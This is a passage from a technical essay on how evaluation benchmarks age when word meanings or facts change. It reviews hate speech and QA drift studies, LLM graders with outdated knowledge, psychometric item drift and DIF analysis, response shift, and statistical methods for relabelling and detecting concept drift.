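| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

All eight recalculated correlations are clearly above zero under the paper's own formula for confidence intervals. The published correlations among the static benchmarks also don't match the scores. The paper reports 0.39 for HateCheck and Dynabench, but recalculating from the scores gives 0.93. A calculation error seems the most likely explanation.

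Even if the low correlation had been correct, it would have been hard to interpret, because the Singaporean posts differ from the four benchmarks in place, topic and style as well as date, and the ranking averages over all six years. Comparing the 2017 posts with the 2022 posts is more direct. The models rank in nearly the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

This supports the continued use of old benchmarks only if the labels date from the same years as the posts, and the paper does not report when annotators made them. If annotators labelled everything at the end, they could have marked a friendly post from 2017 as hostile because of what one of its words came to mean later. Posts from different years would then all be labelled with the same understanding of the words, so the comparison could not show whether old labels had become stale. The models are also old, with no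 known training data cut-off later than October 2023. DeepSeek LLM-7b followed the instructions on at most 10% of the items in each static benchmark, so its rank there means little.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with newer models. The closest later work looks at how models become outdated rather than how tests do. *ParsHate* (2026) evaluates hate speech detectors on Persian tweets from each year from 2013 to 2022, and finds that training on all the years together gives steadier results. *HALTT* (2026), a project to build a lexicon that dates hateful terms across more than a century, cites several studies in which detectors did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data.

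### When the facts change instead

Reference labels can also go out of date because the world changes. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. Like the question about the prime minister, this is a concept shift without an intent shift, but it makes the score wrong in the same way that an intent shift does.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured this for five benchmarks and eight language models. They had a model pick out the questions whose answers can change over time, and on 18 and 19 July 2025 they searched the web for the current answers. For these questions, they computed three quantities:

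- The *dataset drift score* is the share of questions whose stored answer differs from the current one.
- The *evaluation misleading rate* is the share on which a model gives the current answer and the benchmark marks it wrong.
- The *temporal alignment gap* is a model's accuracy on current facts minus its accuracy on the stored answers.

| Benchmark | Questions that can change | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model | Gap for GPT-4o-mini |
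|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% | 7.6 points |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% | 4.4 points |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% | 13.0 points |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% | 15.6 points |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% | 14.9 points |

The last three columns cover only the questions whose answers can change. On these questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the current facts more often than with the stored answers in all five benchmarks, so its scores on them were too low. Across all the models and benchmarks, 70% of the gaps were positive.

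Two of the drift scores are inconsistent with the other results. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the questions, but the benchmark marked that answer wrong on 17.1% of all questions. On the remaining 60.7%, its answer matched both the current and the stored answer, so those two must be the same. They can therefore differ on at most 39.3% of questions, far below the published drift score of 63.8%. The same reasoning shows that drift on Natural Questions must be at least 35%, but the published score is 24.2%. Both published scores are identical to the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-14B, on current facts, which suggests a copying error. Some of the measured drift will also come from search mistakes, since reviewers found about 90% of a sample of the search's answers accurate.

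Updating the stored answers can reverse a ranking. On BoolQ's roughly 450 changeable questions, Llama-3-8B beats Qwen2.5-14B by 66.0% to 59.1% when scored against the stored answers, but loses by 54.2% to 63.8% when scored against the current ones. The difference between the two models therefore shifts by 16.5 points. Because these questions make up only 13.8% of BoolQ, the difference on the whole benchmark would shift by about 2.3 points, which matters only if the two models' overall scores are close.

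These figures come from asking the questions without the passages that BoolQ normally supplies, which are as old as the labels. When the passages were included, GPT-4o-mini's gap went from 4.4 points to −14.9, because the model gave the outdated answer more often. Jiang and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the models. But BoolQ is a reading test, and if the passage counts as part of the input, the answer it supports is arguably still correct.

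### Larger, secret and harder tests

The usual ways of improving a benchmark address other faults. A larger test set, for example, reduces sampling error. With 1,000 messages, the first moderation model scores 92.3% with a 95% margin of error of about ±1.7 points, and with 100,000 messages the margin is about ±0.2. The model's true accuracy is now 86.8%, which is outside both ranges, so the larger test only estimates its past accuracy more precisely.

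Keeping the test set secret prevents developers from training their models on the answers, which would inflate the scores. It doesn't keep the labels current, and it may even make outdated labels harder to correct, because outsiders who know the new meaning of w can't see the label and object to it.

In each round of Dynabench, people wrote examples to mislead a model, and developers trained a new version on them. *Hatevolution* includes four of these versions. From the first to the fourth, the F1 score on HateCheck rose from 0.62 to 0.95, but the average on the dated Reddit posts went from 0.60 to 0.59. This is probably because sentences that people write to trick a model are unlike what they post on Reddit. Ageing is probably not the reason, since the second and third versions already scored lower than the first on posts from 2017.

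New adversarial examples could still help with w if their writers know the hostile sense, but adding them to a test set doesn't remove the old ones. Suppose the set has 100 old messages with w, of which 95 are labeled "harmless", and the platform adds 100 new ones, of which 60 are insults. The first model, which labels all of them harmless, is right on 95 + 40 = 135 of the 200. The second, which labels all of them insults, is right on 5 + 60 = 65, so the worse model still scores higher. The platform would have to add 450 new messages with the same share of insults for the two models to tie.

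Some researchers now generate new test items by machine. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, simulate different personas writing harmful content, and report about as much variety in language and topic as in human-compiled collections. The method is easy to repeat, but if the generating model has learned only the friendly sense of w, it will not produce messages that use w as an insult.

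Other studies update the text and keep the answer. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) replaced the Wikipedia passages in reading tests with later versions that still contained all the information needed to answer the questions. Average accuracy on BoolQ was more than 30% lower on the passages least similar to the models' training data than on the most similar ones. This is a serious weakness, but it is again the reverse of an intent shift, in which the text stays the same and the correct answer changes.

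High agreement among annotators does not protect against this either. If the platform had shown its annotators only the text when it built the test set, they would probably all have labelled every message containing w "harmless". They would have agreed perfectly on these messages, even though 5% of the labels were wrong. Today 60% of those labels would be wrong, but the recorded agreement would still be perfect, because it only measures how similarly the annotators read the messages on the day of labelling.

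### Graders with an old dictionary

Many evaluations now use a language model as the grader. The grader can score a system on today's messages without stored labels, but it may have learned an outdated meaning of a word. Suppose it counts "harmless" as the right label for every message with w and judges all other messages correctly. It then gives the first model 82.8 + 10 = 92.8% and the second 82.8%. The true figures are 86.8% and 88.8%, so the ranking is wrong again, even though every input is new.

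An obvious remedy is to tell the grader about the new meaning. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this with 13 graders that judged whether a user's request was safe. The team wrote 194 requests with slang or references from after July 2024, a date close to the end of the graders' training data. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. With explanations, some smaller models did about as well as GPT-5.2.

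But explanations helped mainly when a grader had no strong prior judgement. Graders rarely changed their judgement when the explanation or the safety rules in the prompt contradicted what they had learned in training. Explanations are therefore less likely to help with an intent shift than with a newly coined word, because w already has an earlier sense that can interfere.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found something similar with slurs reclaimed by the communities they target. They gave 300 posts to four general language models and four moderation systems, and compared the results with the judgements of at least five community members per post. None of the eight reliably agreed with the community. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. The general models tested, such as GPT-4o and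 Llama 3, are a few generations old.

One can also give the grader a corrected reference answer, but the grader may not follow an answer that conflicts with its own. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced the correct answers in four question sets with wrong ones and told 13 models to grade only by the answer supplied. With random replacements of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected responses that matched the supplied answer. With plausible replacements, which are closer to a real update, its accuracy fell to 77.1%.

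GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, so the problem may be shrinking. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that newer models could instead make biased grading worse, because GPT-5.2 had the steepest drop in performance on a related task when the prompt contradicted its knowledge. That evidence is indirect, though, while the GPT-5 result comes from actual grading. All the models had less trouble with facts that change quickly, probably because their beliefs about them were weaker, so a long-established word would presumably be among the harder cases.

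Recent graders can also fail in the opposite way, by trusting an outdated reference. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The graders received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents and, in some runs, a line from a register of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the register's entries, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each grader caught.

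| Grader | With the documents only | With the incomplete register as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

When warned that the register was incomplete, all the graders except Gemma recovered most of the catches they had lost, but false alarms also increased. On a moderation platform, the register might be a guideline that still lists w as a friendly word. A grader that obeyed it would treat w as friendly even in messages it could otherwise have recognised as hostile.

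### Tasks on which scores hold up

Many benchmarks seem to age slowly. Even in the study by Jiang and colleagues, outdated answers are a small part of each test. In the three benchmarks with plausible drift scores, they affect 0.8% of questions in TriviaQA, 3.2% in SelfAware and 7.2% in TruthfulQA (the share of changeable questions multiplied by the share of those that are out of date). By the rule above, correcting them could change the difference between two models by at most 1.6, 6.3 and 14.4 points respectively. The actual change would normally be much smaller, because models tend to agree on many of the questions.

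Rankings can also stay the same when all the questions are replaced. *YourBench* (2025) used language models and a few Wikipedia pages per subject to write new versions of seven subject tests from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark. Eight models scored lower on the new questions but ranked in the same order. The subjects included astronomy and anatomy, in which most textbook facts and terms are stable, so this is evidence that the ranking did not depend on the particular questions. It doesn't show what happens when the same question comes to mean something else.

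Chang and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.2 points on later product reviews, which also suggests slow ageing. Their comparison could have revealed a larger decline because, unlike a fixed test set, it used new texts with their own labels. People evidently praise and criticise products in much the same words from one year to the next.

A small average decline can hide a large change in a few texts, as it does with w. A study that happened to sample only messages without w would correctly report no decay.

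## How human testing handles questions that change meaning

Makers of school exams and health questionnaires also reuse old questions, and psychologists have studied for decades what those questions measure when they are reused years later. *Construct validity* is their term for the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure (the *construct*), such as reading ability or depression. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that AI researchers often report a benchmark score as if it were the capability itself. Users want to know whether a model can do mathematics, but its score on one set of problems is only partial evidence of that.

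Comparing scores from different years requires measurement invariance, which for an item (a single question) means that

P(answer | ability, period) = P(answer | ability)

When a test question keeps its meaning, two equally able pupils have the same chance of answering it correctly, whichever year they take the test. Average scores can still rise, because pupils can become more able. But this equality fails if pupils begin to read the wording differently.

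Nobody can observe ability directly, so psychologists estimate it from the answers. A common model in *item response theory* is

P(right) = σ(a · (θ − b)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's *discrimination*, which determines how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Under measurement invariance, a and b are the same in every period.

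### Anchor items and drifting difficulties

Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so the predicted answers stay the same. The difficulties from two separate years therefore have no common zero point. Test makers solve this by including *anchor items*, which they believe have not changed, in both years' tests. Word vectors from two periods need anchor words for much the same reason.

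Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the first year, and −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 in a later year. The whole scale has moved down by 0.5. If another item goes from 0.2 to 1.1, its later difficulty on the original scale is 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6, so it has become harder by 1.4 logits, the unit of the scale. A pupil with an ability of 0.2 used to have a 50% chance of answering it correctly and now has a 20% chance.

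Such a change over time is called *item parameter drift*. It can be caused by a word taking on a new meaning, but also by leaked answers or a topic that schools no longer teach. It can appear even in carefully matched tests. In *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, researchers gave people seven versions of an ability test, with items that had matched in difficulty in an earlier trial. In the part of the test they checked for invariance, the items' difficulties and discriminations differed between sessions. The researchers warn that when this happens, changes in scores do not represent changes in the ability the test is meant to measure.

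Anchors help only if they stay the same. If every item becomes harder by the same amount, the estimated difficulties don't change and the pupils merely look less able. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) lists two assumptions behind statistical methods of this kind: only a minority of the items have shifted, and most people have shifted in the same direction. If half the respondents start to read a question more strictly and the other half more leniently, the two changes can cancel out.

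### Comparing people with the same score

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if people of the same ability but from different groups have different chances of giving a certain answer. The groups can be speakers of two languages or pupils from two years. The Mantel–Haenszel method tests for DIF by sorting people into bands by test score and comparing the groups within each band.

Suppose a vocabulary test from 1975 asks what a wireless is, and the right answer is a radio. A school reuses the test in 2025, when many pupils think of an internet connection instead. Five hundred pupils take the test each year.

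| Score on the test | 1975: right | 1975: wrong | 2025: right | 2025: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 140 | 10 | 40 |
| Middle | 120 | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| High | 90 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| All | 270 | 230 | 270 | 230 |

In every score band, the 2025 pupils did worse on this item than pupils in the earlier year. Among high scorers, for example, the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 67%. The overall share doesn't show this change. It was 54% in both years because the 2025 pupils did better on the test as a whole.

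The method combines the bands into a single odds ratio:

α = Σ_k (A_k · D_k / N_k) / Σ_k (B_k · C_k / N_k)

For band k, A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers in 1975, C and D are those in 2025, and N is the total number of pupils. For the table, this gives

- numerator: 60 × 40 / 250 + 120 × 90 / 350 + 90 × 100 / 400 = 9.6 + 30.9 + 22.5 = 63.0
- denominator: 140 × 10 / 250 + 80 × 60 / 350 + 10 × 200 / 400 = 5.6 + 13.7 + 5.0 = 24.3

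so α is 2.59. Among pupils with similar scores, the odds of a right answer were about 2.6 times as high in 1975. If the item worked the same way in both years, α would be about 1. Test makers often convert it to Δ = −2.35 · ln α, which is −2.24 here. By a common convention, a statistically significant Δ beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as large.

The calculation doesn't show why the item has changed. To find out, somebody has to read the answers and notice that pupils wrote "wi-fi". The method also relies on the other items to match the pupils, so it fails if most of those items have changed too.

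### When respondents redefine the question

A question such as "How is your quality of life?" has no right answer, and respondents judge themselves by their own standards, which can change. In 1976, Golembiewski and colleagues, who studied organisations, distinguished three kinds of change between two rounds of a questionnaire:

- *Alpha change*: the respondents' condition has changed, and they use the scale as before.
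- *Beta change*: they have recalibrated the scale, so the same number stands for a different level.
- *Gamma change*: they have redefined the concept that the question asks about.

Health researchers call it *response shift* when patients recalibrate a rating scale or redefine the concept they are rating. In *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) define it as any effect that makes the change in scores differ from the change in what the questionnaire is meant to measure. In their example of recalibration, a patient rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. He then suffers renal colic, which is far more painful than anything he had imagined, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. In their example of redefinition, a person who has been through a depression now counts exhaustion as part of mental health instead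 of physical health.

Gamma change is the closest counterpart to an intent shift, because the wording stays the same but people interpret it as a different question.

The term "response shift" comes from Howard and colleagues, who in 1979 studied a course intended to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before it, but said in interviews that it was beneficial. The researchers suspected that the participants now judged themselves more strictly. They proposed the *then-test*, in which people answer the questionnaire twice after the course, first about themselves now and then about themselves as they were before the course. Both sets of answers should then reflect the same standard.

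*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Marmura, Getgood and Bryant, 2026) used the then-test with 171 patients who had a torn knee ligament repaired. Before surgery, and one and two years after it, the patients completed questionnaires scored from 0 (worst) to 100. For symptoms such as swelling and stiffness, the average score rose from 64.4 before surgery to 79.3 a year later, an improvement of 14.9 points. But when patients looked back after that year, they rated their condition before surgery at only 49.2, which makes the improvement 30.1 points. Across all six scores and both follow-ups, the recalled score was 3 to 18 points lower than the original.

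Marmura and colleagues counted a difference of more than 10 points as meaningful, and found one in 52% to 77% of patients, depending on the score. Chance could produce many of these differences. When planning the study, the team assumed that a patient's score varies by about 10 points between occasions. If that figure is a standard deviation, two scores from the same patient will differ by more than 10 points about 48% of the time without any shift. But chance would not make the recalled scores lower on average.

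Faulty memory could do that. People who feel much better may assume they were in a very bad state before, whatever they felt at the time. The original and recalled scores agreed only moderately, with coefficients between 0.27 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Marmura and colleagues concede that their figures probably mix response shift with errors of recall, and that no valid method can separate the two.

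The then-test also assumes that people apply the same standard to both sets of answers. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, a study of what patients think about as they answer, found little support for this. Patients' thinking generally differed more between the follow-up and the then-test, which they completed close together, than between the original questionnaire and the follow-up. They also often described their earlier condition differently than they had at the time.

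The size of the effect depends on the subject. In *Assessment of two different types of bias*, medical students rated their own performance, and replacing their original ratings with a then-test changed their measured progress by only 3.3% on average. Questions about quality of life are probably more open to reinterpretation.

Evidence of gamma change comes mostly from interviews. In a related study, Marmura's team showed patients their original answers after the then-test and asked about the differences. The patients explained that their frame of reference had changed, and did not defer to the earlier answers. The researchers concluded that many had redefined quality of life and given sport a different priority. This suggests that poor memory does not fully explain the differences, although people asked to explain a discrepancy will usually find a reason for it. *Response shifting*, a review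 of qualitative research, found 14 studies that reported evidence of response shift, but in 10 of them the researchers mentioned other possible explanations.

Statistics can also suggest a redefinition. If answers to a question about exhaustion begin to rise and fall with answers about mood, respondents may have come to see both as parts of the same condition. Sébille and colleagues note that such patterns are not proof. In their example, patients rate their acute pain lower while their general pain remains much the same. They may have become used to acute pain or taken a painkiller that relieves only that kind.

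### A stable test of a changing skill

A test can pass all these checks and still become less useful. Gui (2026) argues in *When the Target Domain Changes* that this may be happening to English tests such as TOEFL and IELTS. Candidates take them without assistance, and universities treat the scores as evidence that applicants can study in English. But many students now read, draft and revise with AI tools. Gui calls this mismatch *construct drift*, in which the skills a setting requires change while the test's tasks, marking criteria and interpretation remain tied to the old ones.

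The usual statistics can miss construct drift because they compare parts of the test with each other, or with other tests built on the same assumptions. Examiners may agree on the marks as closely as ever while the timed essay becomes less like the writing that students do at university. Gui distinguishes construct drift from item parameter drift and from a loss of measurement invariance. P(answer | ability) can stay the same every year, with "ability" still meaning unaided English, while how well that ability predicts success at university changes.

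Gui presents no new data and calls construct drift a hypothesis. Several studies Gui cites found that English scores only partly predicted academic results, and that how well they did so depended on the test and the subject, so a weak correlation today would not prove that anything had changed. Better evidence would come from testing whether the scores predict how well students do on coursework done with AI tools. Gui would keep the unaided test, which still shows whether somebody can judge a translation or a summary, and develop a separate one where all candidates use the same restricted AI assistant.

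Similarly, the old benchmark for the moderation classifier still measures a skill consistently, but it is no longer the skill the platform needs.

### What carries over to AI benchmarks

Each new class of pupils has grown up with the current meanings of words, so a change of meaning will eventually affect their answers, but models keep the meanings they learned until somebody retrains them. For a benchmark, psychometric methods start from a table of whether each model's answer to each item matches the reference label. Difficulty, discrimination and the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio all come from this table, so, like the benchmark score, they stay the same when people begin to use w as an insult. Adding newer models that have learned only the friendly sense changes these statistics only by chance, because those models match the old label as often as equally able older models do.

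The statistics can reveal the change only if some models have learned the new meaning. Suppose 95% of older models label a message containing w "harmless", as the benchmark does. Newer models do just as well on everything else, but some of them treat w as hostile and always label the message "insult".

| Newer models that read w as hostile | Newer models whose answer matches the label | α | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
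| 0% | 95% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 90% | 2.1 | −1.7 |
| 20% | 76% | 6.0 | −4.2 |

Even at 5%, the effect is large by the usual convention, but with 100 models in each group it would come from about five models and could easily be chance. At 20%, the difference would be easy to see. The benchmark would still score the better-informed models as wrong, and the worse classifier scored higher on the old test set for the same reason.

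An outdated label would then look like an ordinary labelling error, and item statistics can detect some of those. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated difficulty and discrimination from the answers of 102 language models, and found that many items with low discrimination had wrong labels. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used the answers of 1,000 models to the 14,042 questions in MMLU. Human reviewers had earlier checked 5,984 of these questions and found errors in 374. The faulty questions had an average difficulty of 1.86, against −0.10 for the others, presumably because many models gave the right answer and were marked wrong. An outdated label that every model agrees with would not make its question look hard in this way.

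Hofmann and colleagues use these statistics to choose the most informative items for each model, which mostly excludes items with low discrimination. This makes benchmark scores more reliable when the labels are simply wrong. But if the labels have become outdated, this selection could remove the messages that most need new ones.

Paquin and Jain also came close to studying item parameter drift. They estimated the difficulty of the MMLU questions once from 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama-2, and once from 606 later ones, such as Llama-3 and Qwen2. The two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.832, and noise in the estimates limited the expected correlation to about 0.967, so the order of difficulty was similar but not the same. Paquin and Jain ran this comparison to check their other results, and did not examine which questions had changed in difficulty or why. Some later models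 may have seen the questions in training, which would also change the apparent difficulty.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) also looked for DIF across translations. They tested about 100 models on a mathematics benchmark in eleven languages and a general knowledge benchmark in seven. Their anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then compared each remaining item's difficulty in English with its difficulty in the other languages.

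| Benchmark | Items with significant DIF | Average shift in difficulty | Most affected language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 48.3% | 1.14 logits | Swahili and Telugu, 63% |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | 31.8% | 1.50 logits | Swahili, 69% |

These percentages leave out the anchors. If none of the anchors had changed, the shares of all items would be about 36% and 24%. A translated question should mean the same thing as the original, so some of these items may be mistranslated. Others may contain words that the models handle less well in Swahili than in English. The statistics cannot distinguish between these two causes, and Dhar and colleagues recommend checking individual items and retranslating or removing the faulty ones.

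Differential item functioning (DIF) is also common when the text and its meaning are the same for everyone. Paquin and Jain compared families of models on the English MMLU questions, with the Llama family as the reference. DIF analysis flagged 42.9% of the questions for Mixtral models, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. Someone searching the flagged Mixtral questions for changes in meaning would have to read about 6,000 of them, and possibly none would have changed in meaning.

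Matching is a smaller problem. The Mantel–Haenszel method needs a score that measures one ability, and a single MMLU score should usually be good enough. Paquin and Jain argue that MMLU mixes factual recall with reasoning, but they estimate a correlation of 0.965 between models' abilities on scientific and technical questions and on all the others. They also warn that 22% of the 50 models with the best overall scores are not among the top 50 on scientific and technical questions. This is weak evidence for two separate abilities, because the figure was 22.4% for random groups of subjects of the same size.

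A more serious difficulty is that many models are modified copies of the same base model and have probably inherited its understanding of words, so their answers are not independent. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 models included 869 distinct ones and only 50 combinations of base family and size. If no base model has learned the hostile sense of w, hundreds of copies can agree with the outdated label. Anchors may be more useful with people, for example as control items for annotators, because people can learn a new meaning without retraining.

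## Collecting fresh labels for the same inputs

If every available model has learned only the friendly sense of w, the platform has to ask people what today's messages mean. When only the intent behind the messages shifts, the inputs stay the same, but these fresh labels can change. The remaining problems are practical, starting with what to ask people.

### Old messages and new ones

Suppose somebody wrote "Nice one, w" to a friend five years ago and meant it kindly. The right label for that message is still "harmless", whatever w has come to mean since. An annotator who marks it as an insult today has misread it. To learn what people mean when they send "Nice one, w" now, the platform has to label new messages.

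Search queries and short messages often recur word for word, so old and new uses of the same text are easy to find, but longer messages rarely recur. The platform could ask annotators what an old text would mean if somebody sent it today. But if they choose the most likely meaning, they will label every message containing w harmless until more than half of the uses of w are insults, and then label every one an insult. The measured share of insults would jump from 0% to 100%. Comparing a sample of new messages containing w with a sample of old ones is safer, even if the texts don't match.

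Annotators also need more than the text, or they can do no better than the classifier. Earlier messages, the reply, and what the two people usually say to each other can help. The sender knows the intent but has a reason to deny an insult, while the recipient knows only how they interpreted the message. Asking both about a small sample would give a rough estimate of how often outside annotators are wrong.

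A workable protocol looks like this:

1. Draw a random sample of new messages, and add extra ones containing any word under suspicion.
2. Show annotators each message in its context, but hide the classifier's answer.
3. Ask separately what the sender meant and what the platform's rules require, so that a new rule does not look like a new intent.
4. Mix in control messages whose right labels are already known.
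5. Compare the results with those of the earlier period, using a test chosen in advance.

### How many labels it takes

In the running example, the classifier's error rate rises from 7.7% to 13.2%. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ by comparing two random samples, the platform needs about

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

labels in each period, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change (the test's *power*). The table also covers smaller shifts. For its last column, the platform labels only messages with w, so the rates are the shares of insults among them, starting from 5%.

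| Insults among messages with w, later | Error rate, later | Labels per period, random messages | Labels per period, only messages with w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.2% | about 5,400 | 76 |
| 40% | 11.2% | 1,096 | 22 |
| 60% | 13.2% | 485 | 11 |

The figure of 11 is slightly too low because the formula is an approximation that works badly for small samples. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, has a power of only about 71% with 11 labels per period and requires 13 to exceed 80%.

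Labelling only messages with w takes far fewer labels, but someone must already suspect w. A random sample can be searched for suspicious words after it is labelled. Among 485 random messages, about 48 contain w, and about 29 of those are insults after the shift, compared with two or three before. Even if the platform tests 200 words and tightens the significance threshold to match, around 30 messages with w from each period are enough. A random sample of 300 messages from each period would supply them, so testing word by word can take fewer labels than testing the overall error rate. The samples can be this small because w appears in about 10% of messages. They would have to be ten times as large for a word that appears in 1%.

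If the platform already knows the old error rate precisely from a large test set, it needs only 216 new random labels. It then has to assume that the old and new annotators apply the same standards, which is doubtful.

The cost is modest. At the two cents per label that Sethi and Kantardzic's estimate implies, 485 labels cost about $10. Judging a message in context takes longer, and several people should judge each one. But even with five judges at a dollar per judgement, 485 messages from each of the two periods would cost $4,850. Random sampling costs more when the shift must be caught early, because detecting a rise to 20% takes eleven times as many labels as detecting a rise to 60%.

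### Paired labels and continuous checks

When the same texts occur in both periods, the platform can pair each old message with a new one that has identical text. The classifier gives both the same answer, so it is right on one and wrong on the other only if the labels differ. McNemar's test uses only these pairs. If the classifier is right only on the old message in b pairs, and only on the new one in c pairs, the test statistic is

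χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In 200 random pairs, about 20 contain w. A typical result might be b = 11 and c = 1, which gives 100 / 12 = 8.3. With so few differing pairs an exact version of the test is safer, and it gives a p-value of 0.006.

If the right labels of messages without w never change, 151 pairs are enough, compared with 485 messages per period without pairing. But annotators are not perfectly consistent. If the two labels also differ in 10% of the pairs without w, equally often in each direction, the required number of pairs rises to about 385.

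If a platform repeats such a test every week at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%. A *sequential test* limits this risk while allowing continuous checking. Suppose the platform labels new messages containing w one at a time. An insult is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 times as likely under the later mix of intents as under the original one, and a harmless message is 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42 times as likely. The platform multiplies these factors together as the labels come in, and raises an alarm if the product reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the checking continues.

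After the shift, this takes fewer than four labels on average, because two insults in a row already give 144. The test is fast partly because it assumes the platform knows both mixes in advance. It slows down after a long quiet period, because twenty harmless labels reduce the product to about 0.00000003, and later insults must first raise it back to 1. The usual solution, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, is to reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This makes false alarms inevitable in the long run, but with a threshold of 1,000 they occur at most once per 1,000 labels on average, and the test still detects the shift after about seven labels.

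### Letting software choose what to label

Some programs choose which inputs people should label instead of sampling at random. In *Request-and-Reverify*, Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018) proposed requesting labels only when a monitor that doesn't use labels detects a possible change. The method then uses the labels to confirm or reject the alarm, which reduces false alarms. But it requests no labels if the monitor detects nothing. On a synthetic dataset called 4CR, in which P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not, both versions of the method requested no labels and missed every change. Three older methods that use all the labels did well on the same dataset.

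One version also failed on a stream of newsgroup posts. It tested each feature separately, detected no change and requested no labels, so the classifier's accuracy was 57%, the same as without any updates. The other version monitored the classifier's uncertainty, detected all the changes and reached 85% accuracy using 31% of the labels. Uncertainty is calculated from the inputs, so they had presumably changed in a way the separate tests missed.

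Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, avoid this weakness by requesting labels continuously. Their program, CDSeer, sorts the latest 1,000 inputs into clusters, and an expert labels one input from each. The expert labels at most about 1% of the inputs. CDSeer keeps the 15 newest labels, spreads them to similar unlabelled inputs, and trains a second model, the "inspector", on the result. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of Page's method, raises an alarm when the inspector's predictions begin to differ more often from the deployed model's. This comparison can reveal a pure concept shift, which a comparison of two fixed models cannot, because the inspector keeps learning from fresh labels.

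Three of the datasets contain known changes in P(y|x) and no change in P(x). One is from the telecommunications company Ericsson, where equipment upgrades changed how network delays and instability relate to congestion. The other two are synthetic. The table compares CDSeer with ECHO, an earlier program that also requests some labels, and with the Page–Hinkley test applied to all the labels. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real changes, and recall is the share of real changes that are detected.

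| Data | All labels: precision / recall | ECHO: precision / recall / labels used | CDSeer: precision / recall / labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson | 100% / 50% | 14.3% / 100% / 48.1% | 71.4% / 100% / 0.6% |
| SEA | 100% / 100% | 50% / 50% / 100% | 61.5% / 80% / 0.6% |
| Sine | 100% / 50% | 100% / 50% / 0.03% | 48.1% / 80% / 0.6% |

On Ericsson's data, CDSeer made 80 requests for labels in a month, compared with ECHO's 22,459. Pham and colleagues report a "57.1% improvement in precision", but this is the difference in percentage points between 14.3% and 71.4%, so precision was five times as high. They also write that precision exceeded 58.9% and recall exceeded 90% on these three datasets, which does not match their own figures for Sine and SEA. Each dataset has only two changes, so a few more or fewer alarms would alter the percentages considerably.

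They also tested CDSeer on film reviews, reversing every label after a certain point so that praise counted as negative, which is a more drastic change than most real ones. CDSeer reached 80% precision and 80% recall with labels for just under 1% of the reviews.

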